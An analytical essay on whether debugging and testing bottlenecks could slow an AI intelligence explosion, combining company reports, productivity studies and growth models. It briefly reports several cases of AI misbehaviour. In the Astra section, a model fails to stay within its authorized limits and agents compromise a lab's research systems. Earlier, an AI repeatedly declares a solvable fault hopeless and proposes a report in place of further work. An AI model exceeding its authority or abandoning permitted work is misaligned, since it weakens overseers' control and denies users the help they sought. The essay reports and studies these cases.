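Another change in spring 2026 instructed Claude to write shorter answers. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after shipping the instruction, when it ran a broader set of tests that removed one line of the instructions at a time. It undid the change after four days. A small loss like this takes many trials to detect, and the first tests evidently did not cover what the instruction had made worse. Anthropic now plans to test every such change on a broad set of tasks and introduce the riskier ones gradually, which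 should catch more faults but will make those changes slower.

### Finding faults with AI

AI has done better at tracing faults that someone has already noticed. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

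In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 repairs that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. These are the company's own estimates about examples it chose to publish, but the examples involve the slow, unpleasant debugging that the objection is about. The crashing jobs were also convenient to debug, because Claude could try a setting and soon see whether the crashes stopped.

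Training jobs need a lot of debugging. A large job runs on many chips that regularly wait for one another, so one stuck chip can stall the rest. According to @Scale (2026), an engineering conference that covered the use of AI agents on such failures, debugging usually takes hours to days, and sometimes weeks. Someone has to compare records from all the chips and work out which one caused the problem. Existing tools find differences between the records much more easily than the cause of those differences.

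Other faults are difficult because nobody has a good guess about the cause. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI investigated crashes in a service that lets ChatGPT search for information. Functions seemed to finish normally and then jump to a place in memory that contained no code. Neither the engineers nor ChatGPT could explain the evidence. The engineers spent days studying individual crashes, and ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes had occurred on different kinds of machines in several regions.

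They made progress when they collected all the crashes instead of studying a few. ChatGPT wrote a program to classify every crash from the previous year, and the crashes immediately fell into two groups. One group came from a single machine whose processor made mistakes. The other came from an 18-year-old fault in a free library that helps programs recover from errors. The two faults had looked like one, so evidence about each had led them to rule out the correct explanation of the other. The reverse had happened in GPT-4.5's training, where one fault had looked like several.

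The library failed only if a timing signal arrived between two particular instructions, a gap of about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. A signal arrived every 10⁻² seconds, so each recovery from an error had a probability of about

10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

of causing a crash. But an overloaded machine could go through 10⁴ recoveries a second, which meant a crash about every 10⁴ seconds, or just under three hours. A test with a million recoveries would have had only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. OpenAI saw no such crashes until it changed its own code so that each signal used more memory, and they remained rare until the load increased.

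ChatGPT saved a lot of work by writing the program, but people decided to gather the data. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had a similar experience in August 2026 while looking for a fault in the software for Intel graphics chips. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Endures A Debug Session From Hell, 'Enormously Helped' By AI* (2026) quotes his complaint that the AI declared the problem unsolvable several times and proposed writing a report about it instead. An AI working alone might have stopped there, so current AIs probably shorten difficult searches for faults more when a stubborn person supervises them.

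AI can also look for faults before they harm anyone. An engineer writing for SemiAnalysis used AI to search for compiler faults affecting AMD and NVIDIA chips, the same kind of fault that hit Anthropic in 2025. He had AI write programs that tested the compilers on many random inputs, and separately had many agents read the compilers' code. The reading cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. The bugs it found were less serious on average than those found with random inputs, but they included whole classes of bugs that random inputs would rarely trigger. He thought that just one of the bugs could have done far more than $10,000 in damage. By spending money this way, an AI company could avoid waiting weeks for users to notice a fault.

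### More code and faster experiments

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI has greatly sped up their work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a similar share for OpenAI in April. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

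Anthropic also gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

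The rise from 3 to 52 shows how much the models improved at this task, but Anthropic cautions that it does not mean real training became 52 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and a company has presumably already removed much of the waste from its real training code. The task also comes with a clear goal and ready-made checks, whereas an AI improving itself would first have to work out what to measure, as the people using AlphaEvolve spent months doing.

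Anthropic has also tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge and able to see how the investigation had ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a researcher's bad decision, but these results don't show that they make better decisions overall.

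OpenAI published comparable figures in September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had reached this milestone. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than before, though they also have much more computing power. Its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that its research staff worked.

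Even so, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. This is a serious obstacle to letting the agents work alone, because a task can wait overnight for a person however fast the agent works. The figure does not measure how long the interventions took or how many corrected a fault. Some researchers may only have changed their minds about what they wanted. The average also covers months when the agents were improving, so it may understate what they could do by the end.

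OpenAI has some evidence that AI is reducing the time people spend on debugging. Several of its teams held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments were not working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. Researchers apparently ask AI agents instead. These declines are in requests for help rather than hours spent debugging, but they are the most direct sign in either company's figures that people have less debugging to do.

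### Where the saved time goes

Even if debugging and checking get faster, they will take up a larger share of the working time if writing code speeds up more. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because its engineers now have much more code to read. Eight times as much code takes eight times as long to review unless reviewers read faster, check less carefully or leave some of it to AI.

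Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. In a poll in March 2026, 130 members of its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Suppose writing code used to take up a share *f* of their time and is now eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The time needed for the same output is then

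(1 − *f*) + *f*/8.

If they really produce four times as much, this equals 1/4, so *f* was about 86%, and everything else now takes 57% of their time. If they produce only twice as much, *f* was about 57%, and everything else now takes 86%. "Everything else" includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers as well as debugging, and AI has sped up some of those tasks too. The calculation therefore doesn't estimate the share of time spent debugging, but it shows how an enormous gain in writing code could produce only a modest overall gain.

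The true gain was probably below four. Anthropic itself thinks so, and has reported finding no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2025) regarded this as the most reliable lesson of an experiment that timed experienced open-source developers on their tasks with and without AI. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) gives the better-known result, that AI tools made these developers about 20% slower in the first half of 2025.

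METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference. But some developers declined to participate or kept some of their work out of the experiment, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. It now considers this kind of experiment unreliable and is redesigning it.

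These experiments are too old to show what current AIs can do. They still give reason for caution about the poll at Anthropic, because they compared estimates with measured times. They also studied people working on projects they knew well, where an AI has less to explain and perhaps more that it can get wrong.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary in September. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper end, coding activity per release more than doubled. Debugging and review may have absorbed some of the extra effort, but developers may also have put more into each release or started more projects that they never finished. Users' limited interest in new software may have held back downloads. The study shows that faster coding does not speed up everything else equally, but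 it does not show that debugging is the reason.

AI companies have other bottlenecks. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says computing power may become more important as other limits disappear. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, responded to Anthropic's figures by naming data and computing power as obstacles. If an experiment has to wait a week for available chips, finding its bugs a day sooner may not make the next model arrive any earlier. But bugs also waste computing power, because a failed training run uses chips that another experiment could have had, so they may account for part of the apparent shortage of chips.

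### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

A failed check sometimes stops a company from using a new model as planned. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do. OpenAI evidently had the code and computing power to produce the model, so writing code faster would not have brought the release forward.

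This looks like the debugging bottleneck. Nobody can repair the model's behavior by correcting a line of code, so OpenAI would have to change the training or add safeguards, and test the model again. If the tests missed a problem or the new training broke something else, it would have to repeat the process.

But several things weaken this case as evidence for a limit on self-improvement. A company could delay a model's public release and still use it inside the laboratory, under close supervision, to help build the next one. The fault also concerns control rather than ability, and a model that exceeds its authority may still be excellent at designing AIs. OpenAI decided how strict the check should be, and a less cautious company, or an AI that did not care about staying within its limits, might have gone ahead. The report also leaves open how long the repair will take, so the delay could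 be a few weeks or much longer.

OpenAI's experience over the summer suggests that a check on one model doesn't have to slow a laboratory's other work by much. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it added restrictions on work with Astra after early evidence that the model might be dangerously good at hacking.

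Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI devoted to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59.2%. But researchers moved to other models, whose increased use made up about 85% of the loss, and total use of the chips hardly changed. Some of the experiments on other models may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced, since researchers had presumably wanted to use the best model available. Still, researchers could keep looking for better training methods while access to Astra-class models was restricted, and a method that works on one model may be useful for its successor.

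## How the cost of debugging changes the growth curve

A failed check can delay an AI company by weeks without changing whether its progress is speeding up. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether debugging time shrinks along with the rest of the work, stays the same or grows as AIs improve. Three small calculations with invented numbers show how different the results can be.

### Tomasik's two equations

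Tomasik, the engineer who charted programmers' views on takeoff, reduced the usual argument for an intelligence explosion to two equations. Let *I* be the intelligence of AIs at time *t*. While humans build AIs,

d*I*/d*t* = *c*,

where *c* is a constant level of human engineering ability. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every year. Once AIs design themselves,

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*,

so more intelligent AIs improve faster, and growth is exponential.

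He did not trust this argument. For one thing, the constants matter. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and humans add 1 every year, while *k* is 0.1, so that self-improving AIs would grow by about 10% a year. The humans would stay ahead for about 36 years. He also thought that improving something much less intelligent than yourself should be easier than improving something equally intelligent. Humans had been doing the easier job, and AI had not exploded. (That comparison was safer in 2014 than it is now.)

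His other doubt is the debugging objection. He saw no reason why the rate of improvement should be proportional to intelligence, because AIs might become so complicated that even small improvements take a long time. In the second equation, this means *k* falls as *I* rises. The shape of the curve depends on how quickly *k* falls, which he did not specify.

### Work that cannot be sped up

In the simplest case, debugging takes a fixed amount of time while everything else gets faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, covers this. If a share *s* of a job cannot be sped up, and the rest becomes *m* times as fast, the whole job becomes

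1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*m*)

times as fast. Suppose debugging takes up 20% of each round of self-improvement and an AI does everything else ten times as fast. The round then becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times as fast. If everything else becomes a hundred times as fast, the figure is 4.8, and it can never exceed 5.

This limits the speed of progress but not how far it goes. If capability doubled once a year before, rounds that ran five times as fast would double it five times a year, a 32-fold annual increase. Growth would still be exponential, but with a larger growth constant *k*.

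The limit of 5 also holds only if the AI never gets better at debugging. After the tenfold speedup, debugging takes up 71% of the shortened round, so improving it would save more time than improving anything else. If the AI then learned to debug twice as fast, rounds would be 5.6 times as fast as originally.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that if one part of a system improves itself, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks", a claim quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But a bottleneck limits growth for long only if nobody can widen it. Chollet's argument applies equally to debugging, computer chips and data, so it gives no particular reason to think that debugging will be the part that resists improvement. Claude's two-hour search for the setting that crashed Anthropic's training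 jobs suggests that at least some debugging can get much faster.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses similar arithmetic in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm gets at most ten times faster. This assumes that each process takes the same amount of time. His example is search algorithms, which people have studied for so long that there may be little room left to improve them. This is an argument about diminishing returns, because even a perfectly debugged search algorithm cannot be faster than the best possible one.

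### Debugging costs that rise with capability

Debugging might instead become harder as AIs become more capable. Suppose an AI's research output grows as *I*^*a*, and the debugging cost of each unit of improvement grows as *I*^*b*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*a* / *I*^*b* = *k* × *I*^(*a* − *b*).

Tomasik's equation for self-improving AI is the case where *a* − *b* is 1, and his equation for human engineers is the case where it is 0. The table assumes that *I* starts at 1, *k* is 1 per year and *a* is 1.5, so doubling an AI's capability multiplies its research output by 2.8.

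| Debugging exponent (*b*) | *a* − *b* | Growth | Time to grow 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | Infinite after 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | Infinite after 4 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | Exponential | 4.6 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | Like the square of time | 18 years |
| 1.5 | 0 | Linear | 99 years |
| 2.5 | −1 | Like the square root of time | 5,000 years |

Debugging costs can make explosive growth very slow, but in every row of the table, capability eventually passes any level you choose. Even if the cost rose exponentially with capability, capability would still grow logarithmically, as OS/360 did, with no upper limit.

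Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to flatten out or to blow up, because steady exponential growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The table supports that last point, since only one value of *b* gives exponential growth. But "flattening out" must then cover a very wide range of outcomes. For example, when *b* is 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, yet capability still grows 100-fold in 18 years.

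To cap growth, the debugging cost would have to become infinite at some finite level of capability. This could happen if *r*, the average number of new faults per repair, reached 1. As before, the total number of repairs is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*). Suppose *r* rises in proportion to capability and reaches 1 when capability reaches a level *K*. Each improvement then costs 1/(1 − *I*/*K*) times as much as it would without new faults, and exponential growth becomes

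d*I*/d*t* = *kI*(1 − *I*/*K*).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that is running out of room. Growth looks exponential at first, but at 90% of *K* each improvement takes ten times as much effort, and capability never gets past *K*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the same equation to show how explosive growth might end. He says one possible cause is the system's growing size or complexity, which could stop an AI well short of the best possible design.

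However, refactoring could lower *r* and so raise *K*. Debugging would impose a permanent cap only if refactoring also stopped working.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and their values depend on the scale used for capability. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Whether capability becomes infinite in finite time depends less on the scale, because the answer is the same on any two scales where growing without limit on one means growing without limit on the other.

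### A minimum time for each round

These equations treat self-improvement as continuous, as though an AI became slightly more capable every second. But an AI can benefit from a change only after finishing it. Ord argues that the time this takes, the generation time, determines how explosive growth can be.

Suppose each round takes 30 days, mostly for testing, and no later AI can shorten it. If each round doubles capability, twelve rounds take 360 days and multiply capability by 4,096. Capability stays finite, but it grows extremely fast. Thorstad takes an intelligence explosion to mean that AIs become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and objects that exponential growth is often too slow for this. Doubling every two years, for example, would take 20 years to produce a thousandfold increase. With 30-day rounds, the same increase would take 300 days. Whether debugging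 would prevent an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how long each round must take, as well as on whether there is a minimum time.

Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the gains from those rounds add up without limit. Rounds that keep halving in length, as in the speed explosion, meet the first condition. Rounds of 30, 15, 10, 7.5 and 6 days, where round *n* takes 30/*n* days, also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their total length grows without limit. A minimum debugging time of even one hour per round would therefore rule out infinite capability in finite time. This result is weak, though, because it rules out only literally infinite capability, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects.

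Growth can accelerate even if each round takes a minimum amount of time. In the example, every round doubles capability, so the doubling time stays at 30 days. Suppose instead that the first round multiplies capability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8, and so on. Each round still takes 30 days, but the doubling time falls from 30 days to 15, then to 10. After twelve rounds, capability has doubled 78 times. Real gains would surely run into other limits long before that. But anyone who expects debugging to prevent acceleration has to argue both that rounds have a minimum length and that the gains per round do not keep growing.

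Debugging might also limit the gains. If bigger changes cause more faults, an AI may have to make smaller changes. But a large gain takes fewer trials to confirm than a small one, which gives the AI some reason to prefer bigger changes.

Today's rounds of improvement vary widely in length. According to Ord, redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The shortest rounds can't produce much growth while the model itself stays the same.

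He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AIs shortened the rounds, then become a fast exponential once the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally level off. Debugging could determine how fast growth is during the exponential period. If testing could never take less than a week, and each round doubled capability, capability would double at most 52 times a year. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would also be much better evidence about the debugging objection than counts of lines of code.

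### Returns to software research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion if the amount of hardware stayed the same. They suppose that AIs can already do all the work of AI research.

They illustrate the question with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AIs on the same hardware. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes 75% as long, and the number of AIs becomes infinite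 after eight months.

Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson measure this by the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates when returns are above 1. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and with returns of 3, each takes 37% less time than the last.

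Estimates from past research fall on both sides of 1. The estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and the estimate for computer chess is 0.8. Eth and Davidson guess that returns for AI software are now between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range, so the estimate does not show whether returns would be above or below it.

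Debugging would lower the returns if each improvement made the next one harder to get working. But the estimates of those returns are based on the work of researchers who also had to debug their programs, so subtracting the effort of debugging would count it twice. Debugging would change the estimates only if the effort it takes rose more steeply in the future than it has in the past, or if AIs were worse at debugging than at the rest of research.

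Eth and Davidson mention debugging as a reason to think progress could be fast. Abundant AI labor could remove bugs and design flaws from every experiment before it runs, which would waste less computing power. They pay more attention to the delay from training new models. If training became 30 times as efficient, they suggest, developers could make each run a third as long and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Repeating this could keep shortening training runs.

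More efficient training does not shorten some tests, such as checking whether an AI can remember something for a month. Suppose every doubling in the accelerating example needs an extra month of testing that no AI can shorten. The doublings then take 3 months, 2.5, about 2.1 and so on, getting closer to one month each. Software improves 32-fold in the first year and about a further 2,000-fold in the second. The delay stops the improvement from becoming infinite after eight months, but people living through those two years might still find its speed worrying.

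### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that returns are likely to shrink because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on it. He attributes these declines to the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AIs would not avoid them.

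This is separate from debugging, since researchers who never made a mistake would still use up the easy ideas first. It is also weaker evidence against an explosion than it appears, because the chip figures imply returns well above 1. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times in that period. Research became 18 times less productive, so keeping up this pace took roughly 18 times as much of it, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of chip capacity. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of 5 to 7 for hardware, but warn that these may be too high.

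Progress in chips did not become explosive, because chips could not do the research themselves and people had to. An AI that could do AI research would supply more of it as it improved. Thorstad has a stronger case when he says that an intelligence explosion is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, since returns to software research with fixed hardware might be as low as 0.5.

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the software engineer Steve Newman illustrates weak returns with a company that spends $10 million a year on factory production and pays $5 million for research that cuts this cost by 3%. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the money. The savings can pay for more research, but far too little to start explosive growth.

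Newman also comes close to describing the debugging problem. He writes that each change takes more effort and achieves less as a system becomes more complex and finely tuned. In a footnote, he adds that it becomes harder to find improvements that do not interfere with earlier ones. In the equation with exponents, this means a positive *b*. He does not estimate how large *b* is, so his argument supports slower growth but is not enough to determine which row of the table applies.

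His other doubts concern computing power and data. A huge workforce of AI researchers would have more ideas than it could test on the available chips, and text written by people might not teach an AI to surpass them. He acknowledges that AIs can already generate training data for other AIs, which could ease the second problem. He cautiously forecasts that when AIs match the best human researchers, progress might double in speed for several years, or AI might only sustain the existing pace for a little longer. But *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes AIs as useful only for routine coding and some work on training data, which is no longer true.

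### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI's contribution to its own development is already large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. It follows the effect of a small improvement around a loop in which better algorithms make AIs more capable, more capable AIs add to research, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities shows whether an improvement leads to a larger or smaller one.

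They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their estimate is about 1 for the effect of research on algorithms and about 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability. Nobody has a good estimate for the remaining link, from capability to research. For the product to exceed 1, it must be more than

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

This means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

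Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made no difference to productivity then and Anthropic's staff are right that it now makes them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. The feedback therefore appears too weak so far, especially since the fourfold figure is probably too high.

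But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their value of 1 for the first link also relies on research inputs having tripled each year. That growth rate may be out of date, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two members of the group call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

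In this model, debugging would mostly affect the link from capability to research. If a new AI writes code much faster but people spend the saved time checking that code, research productivity rises by less than 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that current models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but have low success rates on complex debugging problems. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, and least with work whose results are hard to verify, such as designing a new architecture.

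This uneven help could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training a network involves two kinds of calculation that require equal amounts of computation, and the AI can quickly check improvements to only one of them. Even if that kind came to require no computation, training would still require half as much as before, and further progress would depend on improving the other kind. Amdahl's law applies here too, within a feedback loop. The spurt would end, but another could begin if someone found a quicker way to check improvements to the second kind.

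The model does not separately account for a test that takes a month however capable the AI is. Feedback could pass the threshold while rounds are long, but such a test could then limit growth as rounds get shorter. Ord makes the related point that any measurement of a strong feedback loop today is evidence for an explosion but cannot confirm one, because the outcome also depends on how the loop behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

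### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert thinks AIs will become central to building better AIs, but that friction will use up more and more of the gains. In his Interconnects essay, he calls this "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress over the next few years to look more linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that the range of research that AIs can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers combine many ideas that have to work together. Lambert writes that after a model's initial training, more than 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Such damage is a regression, so this part of his argument concerns debugging. Anthropic's safety experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 fits his argument fairly well, because the AI's best solution came close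 to the released version of Opus 4.8 but did not match it.

Each additional agent also brings less benefit than the last. A researcher might gain a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to propose similar ideas. This is mostly a problem of coordination and diminishing returns, though each agent's work also needs checking. Scripts kept dozens of agents busy in the Bun rewrite, but this is only a partial counterexample because translating a program, unlike research, provides a ready-made list of tasks.

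Lambert also expects people to keep control of the most expensive computing resources and argue over which projects get them, although he thinks this would slow progress only slightly. One reader replied that better models would produce better training data, which would cancel out the effects of complexity. Better models might solve a data problem this way, but good data does not by itself prevent a change from breaking something else.

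The forecast of linear progress is hard to test until someone chooses a scale for measuring it. If AIs gain the same number of points on Epoch's index every year, their progress is linear on that index. But Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so the same progress is exponential in their model.

Friction makes exponential progress linear only if the losses also grow. Suppose each 30-day round would double capability, but friction always wastes 40% of the gain. Each round then multiplies capability by 1.6, and twelve rounds multiply it by about 280 instead of 4,096. Growth is much slower but still exponential. For growth to be linear, the percentage gain would have to shrink each round, from 100% in the first to 50%, 33% and 25% in the next three. Lambert expects losses to increase as companies use more agents and computing power, but he has no measurements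 of how quickly.
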